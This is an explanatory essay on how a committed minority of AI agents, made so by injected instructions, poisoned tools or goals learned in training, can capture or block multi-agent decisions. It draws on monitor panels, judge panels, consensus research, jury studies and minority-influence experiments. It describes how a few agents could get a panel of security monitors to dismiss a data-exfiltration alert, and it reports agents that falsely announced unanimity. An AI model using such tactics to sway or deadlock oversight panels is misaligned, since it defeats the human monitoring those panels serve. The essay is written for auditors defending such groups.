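# How a committed minority of AI agents could steer group decisions

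## What a committed minority is and how groups with AI agents decide

A committed minority is a set of group members, fewer than half, who push the same position regardless of the evidence or what the others say. For example, twelve AI monitors watching a company's network might get an alert that a large amount of data left the network shortly after someone changed an account's permissions. They must either escalate the alert to a human or dismiss it as a routine backup. Nine of them weigh the evidence, but three always push to dismiss it. Anyone who runs such a group would want to know whether those three can get the other nine to dismiss the alert too. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) simulated groups very similar to this one.

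The three are committed agents, and the nine are regular agents, meaning that evidence or peers can change their position. The minority share is three out of twelve, or 25%. Some studies divide by the number of regular agents only, which would make it 33% for the same group, so it's important to check the denominator before comparing two published thresholds. A committed agent isn't wrong by definition. For example, a monitor that escalates every alert is committed, and it will sometimes be right.

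A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act and see the results. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". A monitoring agent, for example, reads an alert, queries a log, reads the result, perhaps queries another log, and gives a verdict. It receives another agent's opinion the same way it receives a line from the log, as text in its input. This makes groups of agents easy to build, but it is also a large part of why a committed minority could steer their decisions.

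### Forms of group decision

A decision rule turns individual positions into a group decision. Familiar rules are majority, two-thirds and unanimity. Another rule, common among AI agents, is that whatever the leader writes becomes the group's decision.

The simplest arrangement is to count independent votes. Several agents, or several runs of one agent, look at the same material without seeing each other's answers, and a program counts the votes. Anthropic suggests this for finding vulnerabilities in code and for screening content, with a higher or lower vote threshold depending on whether false alarms or misses matter more. A later guide, Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), tells developers to choose how to combine answers before they build anything, and offers a majority vote, an average of confidence scores, or deference to the most specialised agent. These methods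 are vulnerable to a committed minority in very different ways. Averaging confidence favours a member that always reports complete certainty, while deference lets a single agent decide the outcome.

Voting can also run inside a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that draws fresh answers at every step until one leads by a set number of votes, k. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which makes a million steps feasible. The scheme relies on independent draws, though. If a fault pushes most of them towards the same wrong answer, the vote selects that answer.

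When agents vote without debating, each can affect the outcome only through its own vote. In a debate, it can also influence the other agents' answers. In the usual protocol, described in *Debate or Vote* (2025), each agent first answers alone. Then, for a fixed number of rounds, every agent reads the previous round's answers from the agents it can see, and all agents revise their own answers at the same time. The group typically decides by majority vote, though some versions require consensus. *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison of debate designs on legal reasoning, found that consensus generally did better with larger models (at least 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model). With models of about 8 billion parameters, voting did significantly better, because agents forced to agree often adopted the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was flawed. Other agents can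 persuade a mistaken agent to change its answer, but a committed agent keeps its answer whatever they say.

Debate between agents has reached commercial tools. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, part of the documentation for its coding assistant, suggests having five agents investigate rival explanations of a software fault and try to disprove each other's theories "like a scientific debate", then writing up whatever consensus emerges. The agent team feature is experimental and off by default.

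Panels of model judges, in which language models grade the output of other language models, are a special case of voting. Developers use the verdicts to compare systems and to select training data. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, describe the common practice of keeping a training example only if enough judges agree on it. If a committed minority captures such a panel, it can also harm the next model, because the panel's verdicts help determine what that model is trained on.

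Agent teams with a final decider don't count votes. In xAI's *Multi Agent*, a beta service whose documentation dates from late November 2026, 4 or 16 agents discuss a request and a leader agent writes the answer. By default, the user receives only the leader's final response and the tool calls, so an auditor has no record of any agent's dissent. In OpenAI's similar *Multi-agent*, a root agent starts subagents, with at most three active at once by default, and combines their results.

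When one agent decides for the group, a minority has to persuade that agent. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave such an agent the answers and reasons of five peers, some of them secretly told to argue for a wrong answer. Most models stayed largely accurate with one or two misleading peers, but accuracy collapsed with three. The deciding agent acted somewhat as if it were counting votes, though it hadn't been told to. Three of five peers is already a majority, so the result is somewhat reassuring about small minorities. But the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old, and the smallest model lost accuracy from the first misleading peer onwards.

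Mixed committees include both people and AI agents. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that it had given a board vote to SKAI, an AI system that analyses documents including the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's report *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members. One vote in eight seldom decides the outcome, but if the other seven members rely on SKAI's analysis, that analysis probably influences decisions more than its vote does.

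### How an agent comes to be committed

Training can leave a model with a goal that its developers did not intend. A monitor that was rewarded for closing alerts quickly might lean towards dismissing every alert, and no argument from a peer would address the cause.

An attacker can inject instructions by hiding them in a web page, an email or a support ticket. The agent reads them along with everything else and treats them as commands. With poisoned data or tools, the agent may reason correctly but from false inputs. If someone alters the knowledge base to list an attacker's storage site as approved, an honest monitor will keep dismissing the alert. Magistrali and Shani intend their fixed dismissers to represent agents with injected goals, agents that rely on poisoned tools or knowledge bases, and agents in a compromised deployment.

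The operator may also have asked for a committed agent. One of Anthropic's sample requests sets up a team of three with one member "playing devil's advocate", who is committed by design and usually harmless. The same kind of instruction, given covertly, produced the bad peers in the experiment by Ko and colleagues.

These cases can look identical in the transcript, where one agent holds the same position round after round, but they need different fixes. Cleaning a database fixes an agent whose position depended on it, while a goal learned in training is present in every new copy of the model.

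### Why copies fail together

Counting seats relies on each seat being able to fail separately, which is doubtful in many current products. All subagents in OpenAI's system share one model and one set of tools, and teammates in Anthropic's run on the lead's model unless someone specifies another. A hidden instruction that works on one member will probably work on any other member that reads the same page. A group of twelve that seems to risk a minority of three could therefore have all twelve members compromised.

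The best measurements here come from panels of judges making ordinary mistakes, with no attacker involved. Suppose n judges make errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ (zero if their errors are unrelated, one if they always err together). The variance of their average error is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what n independent judges would give. Dividing n by that factor gives an effective number of judges:

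n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain and colleagues found ρ of about 0.21 among ten judges, made by giving each of five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) two styles of prompt. The factor is then 2.85, so the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. As n grows, the formula levels off at 1/ρ, about 2.6 for that panel, so adding more similar judges would provide almost no new information. All nine judges were wrong, meaning they disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, on 5.1% of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item.

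Using models from different companies makes a panel's errors less independent than one would hope. Hossain and colleagues also tested a panel of one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, yet they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Combining strong and weak models increased independence more. Six frontier judges had an effective number of 1.9, and adding five open-weight judges raised it to 3.8. However, the majority vote of the three frontier judges was more accurate than that of the mixed panel of eleven, at 93.3% against 91.5%. Because a more independent panel can be less accurate, an auditor who worries about capture should care about independence more than a developer chasing accuracy would.

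Nine regular monitors on one model very likely provide fewer than nine separate obstacles, but 3.5 shouldn't be read as a literal count. Hossain and colleagues warn that the figure doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, and monitors that make the same mistakes aren't necessarily vulnerable to the same manipulation.

### Capture, blocking and partial shift

Capture means that the regular agents, or the group's official decision, move to the committed minority's position. One can happen without the other. If the twelve monitors decide by majority and four of the nine regular agents switch, dismissal wins seven to five, although most of the regular agents still disagree with it. Magistrali and Shani use the regular agents' choices instead, and call a group captured when at least 75% of them (here, at least seven of the nine) choose dismissal for three rounds in a row.

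A minority blocks when it stops the group from reaching a decision but doesn't win the vote itself. If escalating an alert takes ten votes out of twelve, three holdouts can stop it. The harm depends on what happens to an undecided alert. If it stays open, the minority has caused a delay. If it closes automatically after an hour, the minority gets the dismissal it wanted, even though the minutes will show that the group never agreed to it.

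A partial shift is a change in the regular agents' opinions that falls short of capture. On one borderline alert, when the regular agents couldn't see each other's reasons, three committed agents out of twelve argued their case and raised the others' average probability of dismissal by about 21 percentage points. An audit that logs only official decisions can miss such a shift completely. The shift still matters because one more committed agent, or a slightly more doubtful alert, might then tip the group.

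### What kind of question the group faces

Some questions, like those Ko and colleagues used, have a known answer that can be checked, and a single good check can outweigh any number of votes. Clear evidence isn't complete protection, however. On questions about social bias, accuracy began to fall with just one bad peer even when the text gave enough context to settle the answer, though it fell less steeply than on ambiguous versions.

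Other questions are matters of judgment, such as whether a nearly complete set of backup records justifies closing an alert. They have no definitive answer to check against, and a sensible agent should give some weight to what its peers think. That makes it hard to tell reasonable persuasion from capture. Organisations can sometimes replace a judgment with a checkable rule, such as never dismissing an alert while a required audit record is missing.

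The goal of a convention is agreement. It doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on as long as they all choose the same one, so following the others is correct, and a minority that holds out long enough can make it sensible for everyone else to switch. The monitors in Magistrali and Shani's study faced a task that was part judgment and part convention. The alerts in the main tests were borderline, and the prompt said that monitors would gain 100 points for matching a partner's choice and lose 50 for differing. A group told only to be right may well be harder to sway.

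People conform even when the right answer is obvious. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants to match the lengths of lines while everyone else in the room, all actors, gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors on about a third of those trials, and about three-quarters did so at least once. They were much more likely to answer correctly if a single ally did too. Unlike Asch's actors, who were the majority, a committed minority starts with the pressure to conform working against it. Once enough regular agents have adopted its position, that pressure works in its favour, which is why a group may keep its original position when there are two committed agents but switch when there are four.

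### The order of work

An audit of a group starts with its decision rule, which determines how many votes the committed minority must add to its own. Anyone can calculate that number before running a test. The auditor next considers persuasion, which has been studied longest in people. Mathematical models can then estimate the critical mass, the smallest committed minority that overturns the group's position, but the estimate depends on how strongly members follow one another. For AI agents, the auditor has to measure this, and then test the real group by planting committed agents in it. Agents whose role or style of argument gives them more influence than one vote need a separate check, as do committees that include people. Safeguards come last because they depend on where the group is weak. A stricter vote threshold, for example, doesn't protect a team whose weak point is the leader that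 writes the answer.

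## How the decision rule limits a minority, and what juries show

Suppose a group votes once, without discussion. A decision takes q votes out of n, and c members are committed to the same side. They win if q − c regular members also vote their way. They can block the other side if there are at least n − q + 1 of them, because the remaining members then can't reach q. For twelve monitors, three of them committed, this gives:

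| Rule | Votes needed to decide | Regular votes the three need to win | Members needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Two-thirds | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten of twelve | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Unanimity | 12 | 9 | 1 |

A stricter decision rule makes it harder for the three committed agents to win a decision but easier for them to block one. Majority rule is the only rule under which a minority can never block a decision. If undecided alerts close automatically, a unanimity rule lets a single agent committed to dismissing alerts get every alert closed.

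Software often has a default outcome for deadlocks that the operator doesn't notice. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares decision rules for language models that debate each other, including majority, two-thirds and unanimity. In its framework, if the agents have no final decision when the rounds run out, the first agent's solution becomes the answer, so a committed agent that happened to be first would benefit from any deadlock.

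Some rules give a minority more influence than its share of the votes. Where the answer with the most votes wins, three committed members can beat six regular ones who split evenly over three other answers. *Voting or Consensus?* also includes a rule under which each agent distributes up to 25 points among the answers. Suppose seven of nine members lean towards the right answer, each giving it 15 points and the wrong answer 10, while two committed members each put all 25 on the wrong one. The wrong answer wins by 120 points to 105.

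### What committed votes do to accuracy

The usual starting point is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem applies to majority votes between two options. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and the members are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

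Take nine members who are each right with probability 0.7. The majority is right if at least five of them are, which has probability

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k) ≈ 0.90

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. Now suppose two of the nine always vote for the wrong answer. The other seven have to supply all five right votes:

Σ (k = 5 to 7) C(7, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(7−k) ≈ 0.65

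With two committed members, the nine-member group is less accurate than one of its regular members would be alone. Its accuracy is 81% with one committed member, 42% with three, and 17% with four. To get back to 90% with two committed members, the group would have to grow to 21 members.

Under a two-thirds rule (six votes out of nine), a group with two committed members reaches the wrong decision only 13% of the time, compared with 35% under majority rule. But it reaches the right decision only 33% of the time and makes no decision in the remaining 54% of cases. The two-thirds rule is worthwhile if undecided cases go to a person who has time to review them. A unanimity rule is unworkable without discussion, because even nine regular members would all vote the same way only about 4% of the time.

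All of these figures assume independent errors, which groups of similar models don't have. If a shared fault made every regular member wrong on one question in ten, adding members could not raise the group's accuracy above 90%.

### Why agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer

Computer scientists have studied a harsher problem, in which faulty members can send different messages to different members. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) described it using Byzantine generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and anyone, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

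Three generals can't do this if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells a lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat. Either the commander gave two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But a loyal lieutenant ordered to retreat has to retreat for the same reason, so a treacherous commander can split them by giving them different orders. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so a group of nine can tolerate two and a group of twelve can tolerate three.

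The bound applies when members can misreport what others told them. Lamport and colleagues also showed that if nobody can forge a message, loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. Groups are closer to this easier case when their agents all read one transcript that no member can alter.

Neither condition requires the order to be good. Nine members with two faulty ones meet the bound, so a suitable procedure would guarantee that the seven sound members reach the same answer. If all seven start with the same answer, the faulty members can't change it. But if each sound member is right only 70% of the time, the answer they agree on can easily be wrong. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than it sounds for monitors that have to judge whether an alert is genuine.

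The bound also guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and language models asked to agree don't necessarily follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of Qwen3 models try to agree on a number from 0 to 50, when no agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. Without any faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, meaning that all agents settled on a number that one of them had held at the start. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the 8-billion-parameter model in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse. Merely warning agents that some might be faulty reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

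Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four faulty agents to eight sound ones. The groups that failed mostly ran out of time, and few settled on an invalid result. But the faulty agents had instructions to prevent agreement and weren't trying to win it for a number of their own, so the experiment measures blocking rather than capture.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with fifteen sound agents, all using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In one set of tests, with ten runs per setting, agreement fell from 70% with no faulty agents to 10% with two, although the group had seventeen members and the bound requires only seven to tolerate two faulty ones. Agreement rose to 100% when software filtered out the highest and lowest numbers before each sound agent made its next proposal, removing as many from each end as there were faulty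 agents. The filter also worked when it assumed six faulty agents and there were fewer.

However, the faulty agents in this test pushed towards the extremes, which are what such a filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that proposals within the normal range could get past it. The filter also can't help with a vote to escalate or dismiss, because removing three votes from each side leaves the margin unchanged. Both studies used small models, and stronger ones would probably find it easier to agree on a number.

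*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a majority of reasoning agents can shift from one round to the next, whereas classical protocols make a value permanent once a majority accepts it. The timing of the final count can therefore matter as much as the decision rule.

### First ballots and verdicts

Juries provide the best evidence on what happens when members with equal votes also argue with each other. Most American criminal juries have twelve members and must be unanimous, so one juror can block a verdict. If the jurors can't agree, the jury is hung and the case may be tried again.

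In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed how each jury had voted on its first ballot. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies of deliberating juries, reports that the side with a majority on that ballot won the verdict more than 90% of the time. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that deliberation seldom changes the result.

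That conclusion assumes that the first ballot comes before the persuasion. Marla Sandys and Ronald Dillehay checked this by telephoning 142 people who had served on felony juries in Kentucky. First ballots again predicted verdicts well. But the jurors had typically discussed the case to some extent before that ballot, according to *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues. Some minorities may therefore have persuaded the others, or given in, before the first ballot. This problem is easier to avoid with AI agents, because software can record every agent's answer before any agent reads another's.

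Hans and colleagues also had newer data from a National Center for State Courts survey of jurors, judges and lawyers in 382 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Only about two in ten jurors recalled a vote at the start of deliberations, and four in ten said the first vote came in the middle or later. Eleven of the 89 juries with a strong majority for conviction on the first vote ended up acquitting, and 3 of the 71 with a strong majority for acquittal ended up convicting. Minorities overturned about 9% of these strong majorities, roughly the rate Kalven and Zeisel had found for majorities of any size.

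Juries hang less often than the unanimity rule might suggest. Kalven and Zeisel found that 5.5% of juries hung, and in the 1990s the average in large urban state courts was 6.2%, though rates in individual courts ranged from 0.1% to 14.8%. Doubtful evidence makes deadlock more likely. In Kalven and Zeisel's sample, juries hung in 10% of the cases that the judge considered close, compared with 2% of cases that were clear and simple.

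Many hung juries end with only one or two holdouts, including 42% of the 48 that Kalven and Zeisel examined and 19 of the 42 with known final votes in the newer study. But most hung juries were seriously divided on the first ballot, and Kalven and Zeisel inferred that the last holdouts had needed "companionship at the beginning of the deliberations". Committed agents, by contrast, don't need company to hold out.

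Relaxing the unanimity rule reduces deadlock. In Kalven and Zeisel's study, Oregon and Louisiana, which accepted non-unanimous verdicts, had about half the hung-jury rate of the other states, though only 64 of the trials came from those two states. But Hans and colleagues, citing other research, note that juries examine the evidence less thoroughly when they don't need unanimity. Similarly, an AI panel with a lower threshold might stop before anyone has answered a sound objection.

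### What happens to lone dissenters

Jurors often vote for verdicts they disagree with. Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, analysed 367 trials from the same court project, in which 3,497 jurors completed questionnaires. Jurors said what verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". By the most cautious count, 38% of the juries had at least one member who would have decided differently, and other counts gave up to 54%.

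Of the 351 jurors whose own verdict went against the majority of their jury, 269 went along with the majority and 82 held out and hung the jury. Juries that reached a verdict most often had only one dissenter, while half of hung juries had three or more. Dissenters who conformed were less certain of their votes than holdouts were. Race, education and gender didn't distinguish dissenters from the majority.

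The jurors answered after the trial, and Waters and Hans acknowledge that some may have reported the view they held before deliberating. If so, the majority had persuaded some of the jurors who seemed only to have gone along with it. Still, a unanimous verdict probably overstates how many jurors agree with it.

Something similar may happen in language models. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents answered questions that take two steps of reasoning, while scripted peers all repeated a wrong answer. Agents that yielded still represented the intermediate step behind the correct answer when they stated the wrong one. This doesn't show that they still believed the correct answer, since a model can work out that step again from the question. But when an agent changes its answer, an auditor shouldn't assume that its reasoning has changed too.

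Minorities of four do much better than lone dissenters. Sundby's *War and Peace in the Jury Room* combines 90 cases from California and South Carolina in which juries chose between death and life in prison. All 35 juries in which at least nine jurors first voted for death imposed it. With eight first votes for death, ten juries chose death, five chose life and one hung. With seven or fewer, 37 of 39 chose life. In the California cases, every jury with at least five first votes for life chose life.

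The decision rule helped these minorities win. In South Carolina, if a jury can't agree on death, the sentence is automatically life, so jurors who favour life can win by blocking agreement. California's juries can hang, which makes them a better test of persuasion, but only five of those studied started with exactly four votes for life. Two chose life, two chose death and one hung. Sundby concludes that to get a life sentence, it generally takes at least four jurors like the hero of the film *12 Angry Men*, who wins over the other eleven by himself.

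### From the first split to the verdict

In 1973, the psychologist James Davis introduced a way to organise such results, the social decision scheme. It is a matrix with a row for each possible first split and a column for each outcome. The entry d_ij is the probability that a group that starts with split i ends with outcome j. If π_i is the probability of starting with split i, the probability of outcome j is

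P_j = Σ_i π_i × d_ij

The first factor depends on what members think before they talk, and the second on what the discussion does. Devine and colleagues pooled earlier studies into such a matrix. These are some of its rows for twelve-member juries:

| First votes, guilty–not guilty | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung | Number of juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–1 | 92% | 0% | 8% | 25 |
| 10–2 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 17 |
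| 9–3 | 41% | 0% | 59% | 27 |
| 8–4 | 29% | 18% | 53% | 17 |
| 7–5 | 8% | 21% | 71% | 24 |
| 6–6 | 24% | 39% | 37% | 38 |
| 5–7 | 5% | 67% | 29% | 21 |
| 4–8 | 0% | 68% | 32% | 19 |
| 3–9 | 0% | 92% | 8% | 13 |

Most of these were mock juries, in which volunteers decide a made-up or re-enacted case. Mock juries hang far more often than real ones.

A twelve-member panel that needs unanimity starts at 9–3 for conviction if three members are committed to acquittal and all nine regular members initially favour conviction. Of the 27 juries that started with that split, 11 convicted and none acquitted. Those 11 convicted because their three dissenters gave way, which committed members never do. The panel would therefore hang every time unless the three committed members persuaded the other nine, which no minority in those 27 juries did.

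The three committed members have much more influence when the regular members are unsure. If each regular member independently votes guilty with probability 0.7, the most likely first splits are 7–5 for conviction and 6–6, at 27% each. Weighting each row of the matrix by its probability gives 38% acquittals, 16% convictions and 47% hung juries. Since the committed members never agree to convict, those convictions also become hung juries, bringing the total to about 62%. With twelve regular members of the same kind, the matrix gives 13% acquittals, 39% convictions and 48% hung juries. Three committed members therefore nearly triple the acquittal rate and reduce the conviction rate from 39% to zero.

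This estimate is rough because some rows of the matrix rest on fewer than twenty juries, and because a member who never yields may be more or less persuasive than an ordinary dissenter. An AI panel that decides by majority would need a different matrix, which its operator could build by logging first votes and final decisions over a few hundred cases.

### The advantage of arguing for acquittal

Jury majorities for acquittal get their verdict more often than equally large majorities for conviction. Juries that started 9–3 for conviction convicted 41% of the time, while those that started 9–3 for acquittal acquitted 92% of the time. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr identified this pattern in 1988 by combining twelve studies, as Devine and colleagues describe. Two-thirds majorities for conviction got their verdict 67% of the time, and two-thirds majorities for acquittal 94% of the time. The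 conviction figure ranged from 0% to 100% across studies, and the acquittal figure only from 91% to 100%.

If the three committed members in the example pushed for conviction on a panel leaning equally strongly towards acquittal, the panel would convict 12% of the time under the matrix, up from 3% without them. That is far below the 38% success rate they could get by pushing for acquittal. The likely reason is the standard of proof, because one reasonable doubt is enough to argue for acquittal, while a juror who wants a conviction has to answer every doubt.

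Real juries give mixed support for an advantage for acquittal. Among evenly split juries, half of the ten in Kalven and Zeisel's study convicted, as did 71% of the 24 in Sandys and Dillehay's, far more than the 24% in the pooled matrix. Waters and Hans found no advantage for acquittal when they compared first votes with verdicts, but they did find that 35% of jurors who privately favoured acquittal against their majority hung the jury, compared with 12.5% of those who privately favoured conviction against theirs.

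An AI panel's instructions may contain a similar bias. If the prompt told monitors to escalate whenever there was reasonable doubt, members committed to escalation would probably win over the others more easily than members committed to dismissal would. Tests of such a panel should therefore include committed agents on both sides.

### Group size, secrecy and voting order

A minority with the same share of the votes seems to do better in a larger jury. In the pooled data, six-member juries that began 5–1 for conviction convicted 83% of the time and hung 14%. Twelve-member juries that began 10–2 for conviction convicted 65% of the time and hung 35%, although only 17 juries started with that split. The second dissenter probably helps the first hold out, as an ally did in Asch's experiments. Doubling the size of a panel may therefore not make it safer if the number of committed members also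 doubles.

Kerr and MacCoun found in 1985 that the effect of secret ballots depended on the evidence and the size of the jury. Secrecy made no difference to verdicts when the evidence clearly favoured one side. In close cases, public voting made twelve-member juries hang more often but six-member juries hang less often. In Waters and Hans's data, 53% of holdouts reported a secret ballot, compared with 37% of jurors in the majority. This doesn't show that secrecy encourages holdouts, since a jury may choose a secret ballot because it is already divided.

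Voting order has a clearer effect. Davis and colleagues had members of evenly split mock juries vote one after another. When the vote came early, jurors who favoured acquittal and voted fourth, after three guilty votes in a row, were five times as likely to change their votes as jurors who all voted at once. AI agents that answer in turn could be influenced in the same way. If they submit their first answers simultaneously, a few committed agents can't make their view look like the majority's by going first.

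Dividing a group can also give a minority a majority within one subgroup. Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori formed six-member mock juries in which four members favored the death penalty and two opposed it. Half of the juries first met in groups of three, with both opponents in the same group, where they outnumbered the other member. These juries never chose death and usually hung, while juries that met as a whole usually chose death. Systems that divide AI agents into teams before combining their results might help a minority in the same way, so an auditor should check how opinions are split within each team.

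Kerr found that juries moved slowly at first, sped up as they approached agreement and rarely reversed direction. The first change of vote predicted the verdict better than the first ballot did. The foreperson, who leads the discussion, does about 25–35% of the talking. That seems to affect how much money civil juries award, but Devine and colleagues found no study in which forepersons had disproportionate influence on decisions about liability.

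### Juries of language models

In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had twelve language-model agents play the jurors from the film *12 Angry Men*, each with a personality, a speaking style and a list of arguments. In most runs they started 11–1 for conviction, with only Juror 8, the architect, opposed. The agents voted every twelve turns until they were unanimous or three votes in a row passed without anyone changing sides.

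Ersoz tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout in three versions of the experiment, running each combination three times. One version used the standard roles, another told jurors to keep an open mind, and a third did not assign initial votes. Seventeen of the eighteen runs ended in a hung jury. The other ended in an acquittal by a Llama jury with no assigned votes. GPT-4o averaged at most one vote change per run in every version, while Llama averaged two with the standard roles and six when told to keep an open mind.

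The lone dissenter blocked a unanimous verdict nearly every time but almost never won the others over. By contrast, 23 of the 25 human juries in the pooled data that began 11–1 went on to convict. However, Ersoz described Juror 8 as "unshakeable in his commitment to justice" and another juror as "absolutely certain" of guilt, so a unanimous verdict was unlikely from the start. The stopping rule may also have mattered, because three votes span 36 turns, or about three per juror, and human juries often start slowly.

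Ersoz attributes the difference between the models to training on human ratings, which he thinks was heavier for GPT-4o and made it more rigid. But the models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish this. OpenAI also hasn't published the details of GPT-4o's training, both models are now old, and with three runs per combination of a single case, chance could have affected the results a lot. For an auditor, the study's most useful observation may be that some agents, especially those running Llama, announced that the jury was unanimous when it wasn't. A group's decision should therefore come from recorded votes rather than an agent's summary of them.

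Another jury of AI models reached a unanimous verdict. At a mock trial at the University of North Carolina in October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok deliberated over a robbery charge based on a real juvenile case and voted to acquit, although the judge in the real case had found the defendant guilty, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025). But we can learn little about minorities from one trial with three jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) covers many criminal cases and juror profiles, but its simulated jurors don't deliberate.

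Assigned roles don't always make agents rigid. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) gave agents different values to represent in policy debates with no objectively correct answer. Agents with minority values often abandoned them after hearing the majority's arguments. Agents that give way like this can't block a decision for long. If they were regular members of a group facing a committed minority, they might also give way to that minority once it had won over a few others.

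## When a consistent minority persuades people

Most dissenting jurors eventually give way, so jury studies provide little evidence about a minority that never does. Psychologists have studied such minorities in the laboratory since the 1960s, using confederates, who pose as ordinary participants but give answers the experimenter has chosen. A confederate who gives the same answer every time is a committed agent in the strict sense.

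### The blue slides

In 1969, Serge Moscovici and his colleagues Lage and Naffrechoux showed blue slides that differed only in brightness to groups of four real participants and two confederates. Everyone first took a colour test, which showed that the whole group had normal vision. In one version, both confederates called every slide green. In another, they said green two-thirds of the time and blue the rest. Control groups had no confederates, and their members answered privately.

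With consistent confederates, 8.42% of the participants' answers were "green", according to a handbook chapter by Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016), *Minority Influence*. With inconsistent ones it was 1.25%, which didn't differ reliably from the 0.25% in the control groups. Moscovici and Lage (1976), in *Studies in social influence III*, then compared minorities with majorities by adding groups of four confederates and two participants. The share of "green" answers in the two experiments was:

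| Confederates | 1969 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of six, consistent | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Two of six, inconsistent | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Four of six, consistent | not tested | 40.16% |
| Four of six, inconsistent | not tested | 12.07% |
| None | 0.25% | 1.22% |

Only a consistent minority had a visible effect. That effect was about a quarter of a consistent majority's, and slightly smaller than that of a majority that kept changing its answer. If the four participants in the 1969 experiment had erred independently, the two confederates would have won a majority vote on about 4% of the slides. The figure would be higher if the green answers came mostly from a few groups, but the minority would still be far from controlling the group's decisions.

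### Conversion theory and the afterimage test

Moscovici was more interested in what happened afterwards, when the experimenters tested each participant alone with coloured disks that ranged from blue to green. After hearing the consistent minority, participants called some disks green that people usually see as closer to blue. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) point out in *Studies in Social Influence* that this was more common among those who had never said "green" in the group. In the 1976 experiment, only the consistent minority produced such a shift. The consistent majority had changed far more public answers but did not change private judgments.

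Moscovici called this private change conversion. In his theory, people who disagree with a majority compare themselves with the others and wonder why they don't see the same thing. They may go along in public without looking at the slide again. People who disagree with a minority first assume it is wrong, but if it persists and seems sure of itself, they examine the slide to check whether it might be right. They still avoid agreeing aloud, because that would make them deviants too, but their private judgment may change.

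With the disks, though, participants might simply have started using the word "green" more because they had heard it over and over. Moscovici and Personnaz therefore looked for a measure that didn't involve the word. People who stare at a colour and then look at a white screen see its complement, which is yellow-orange after blue and red-purple after green. The participants didn't know this, so they couldn't adjust their answers to fit.

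Participants watched blue slides with one confederate, who called them all green. The experimenter told some participants that 81.8% of earlier viewers had agreed with the confederate (the majority condition) and told others that only 18.2% had (the minority condition). Participants privately rated the color of the afterimage on a nine-point scale from yellow to purple, before and after hearing the confederate's answers. Few participants called any slide green. But in the second of two experiments, with 14 people in each condition, the average rating in the minority condition moved toward purple, from 5.10 to 6.59, by the time the confederate had left the room. In the majority condition it fell from 5.06 to 4.71.

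Taken at face value, this means a minority had changed what people literally saw. Moscovici and Personnaz called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established", and the replications supported their caution. Doms and Van Avermaet found the shift with majorities as well as minorities. Sorrentino, King and Leo, who tested only minorities, found it only in participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Martin later noticed that the original slide let through a lot of green light, so anyone who looked at it harder might see more green. When he used a pure blue slide, the afterimage moved in the opposite direction, whether the confederate represented a majority or a minority.

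The afterimage studies are therefore poor evidence that minorities influence people through a different process from majorities. All of the results fit the more modest idea that a strange answer makes people look again. Moscovici and Personnaz had seen the first replication before they published. They replied that even a complete failure to replicate wouldn't have shown majority and minority influence to be the same, because "there are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality". That makes it hard to see what result could have counted against the theory.

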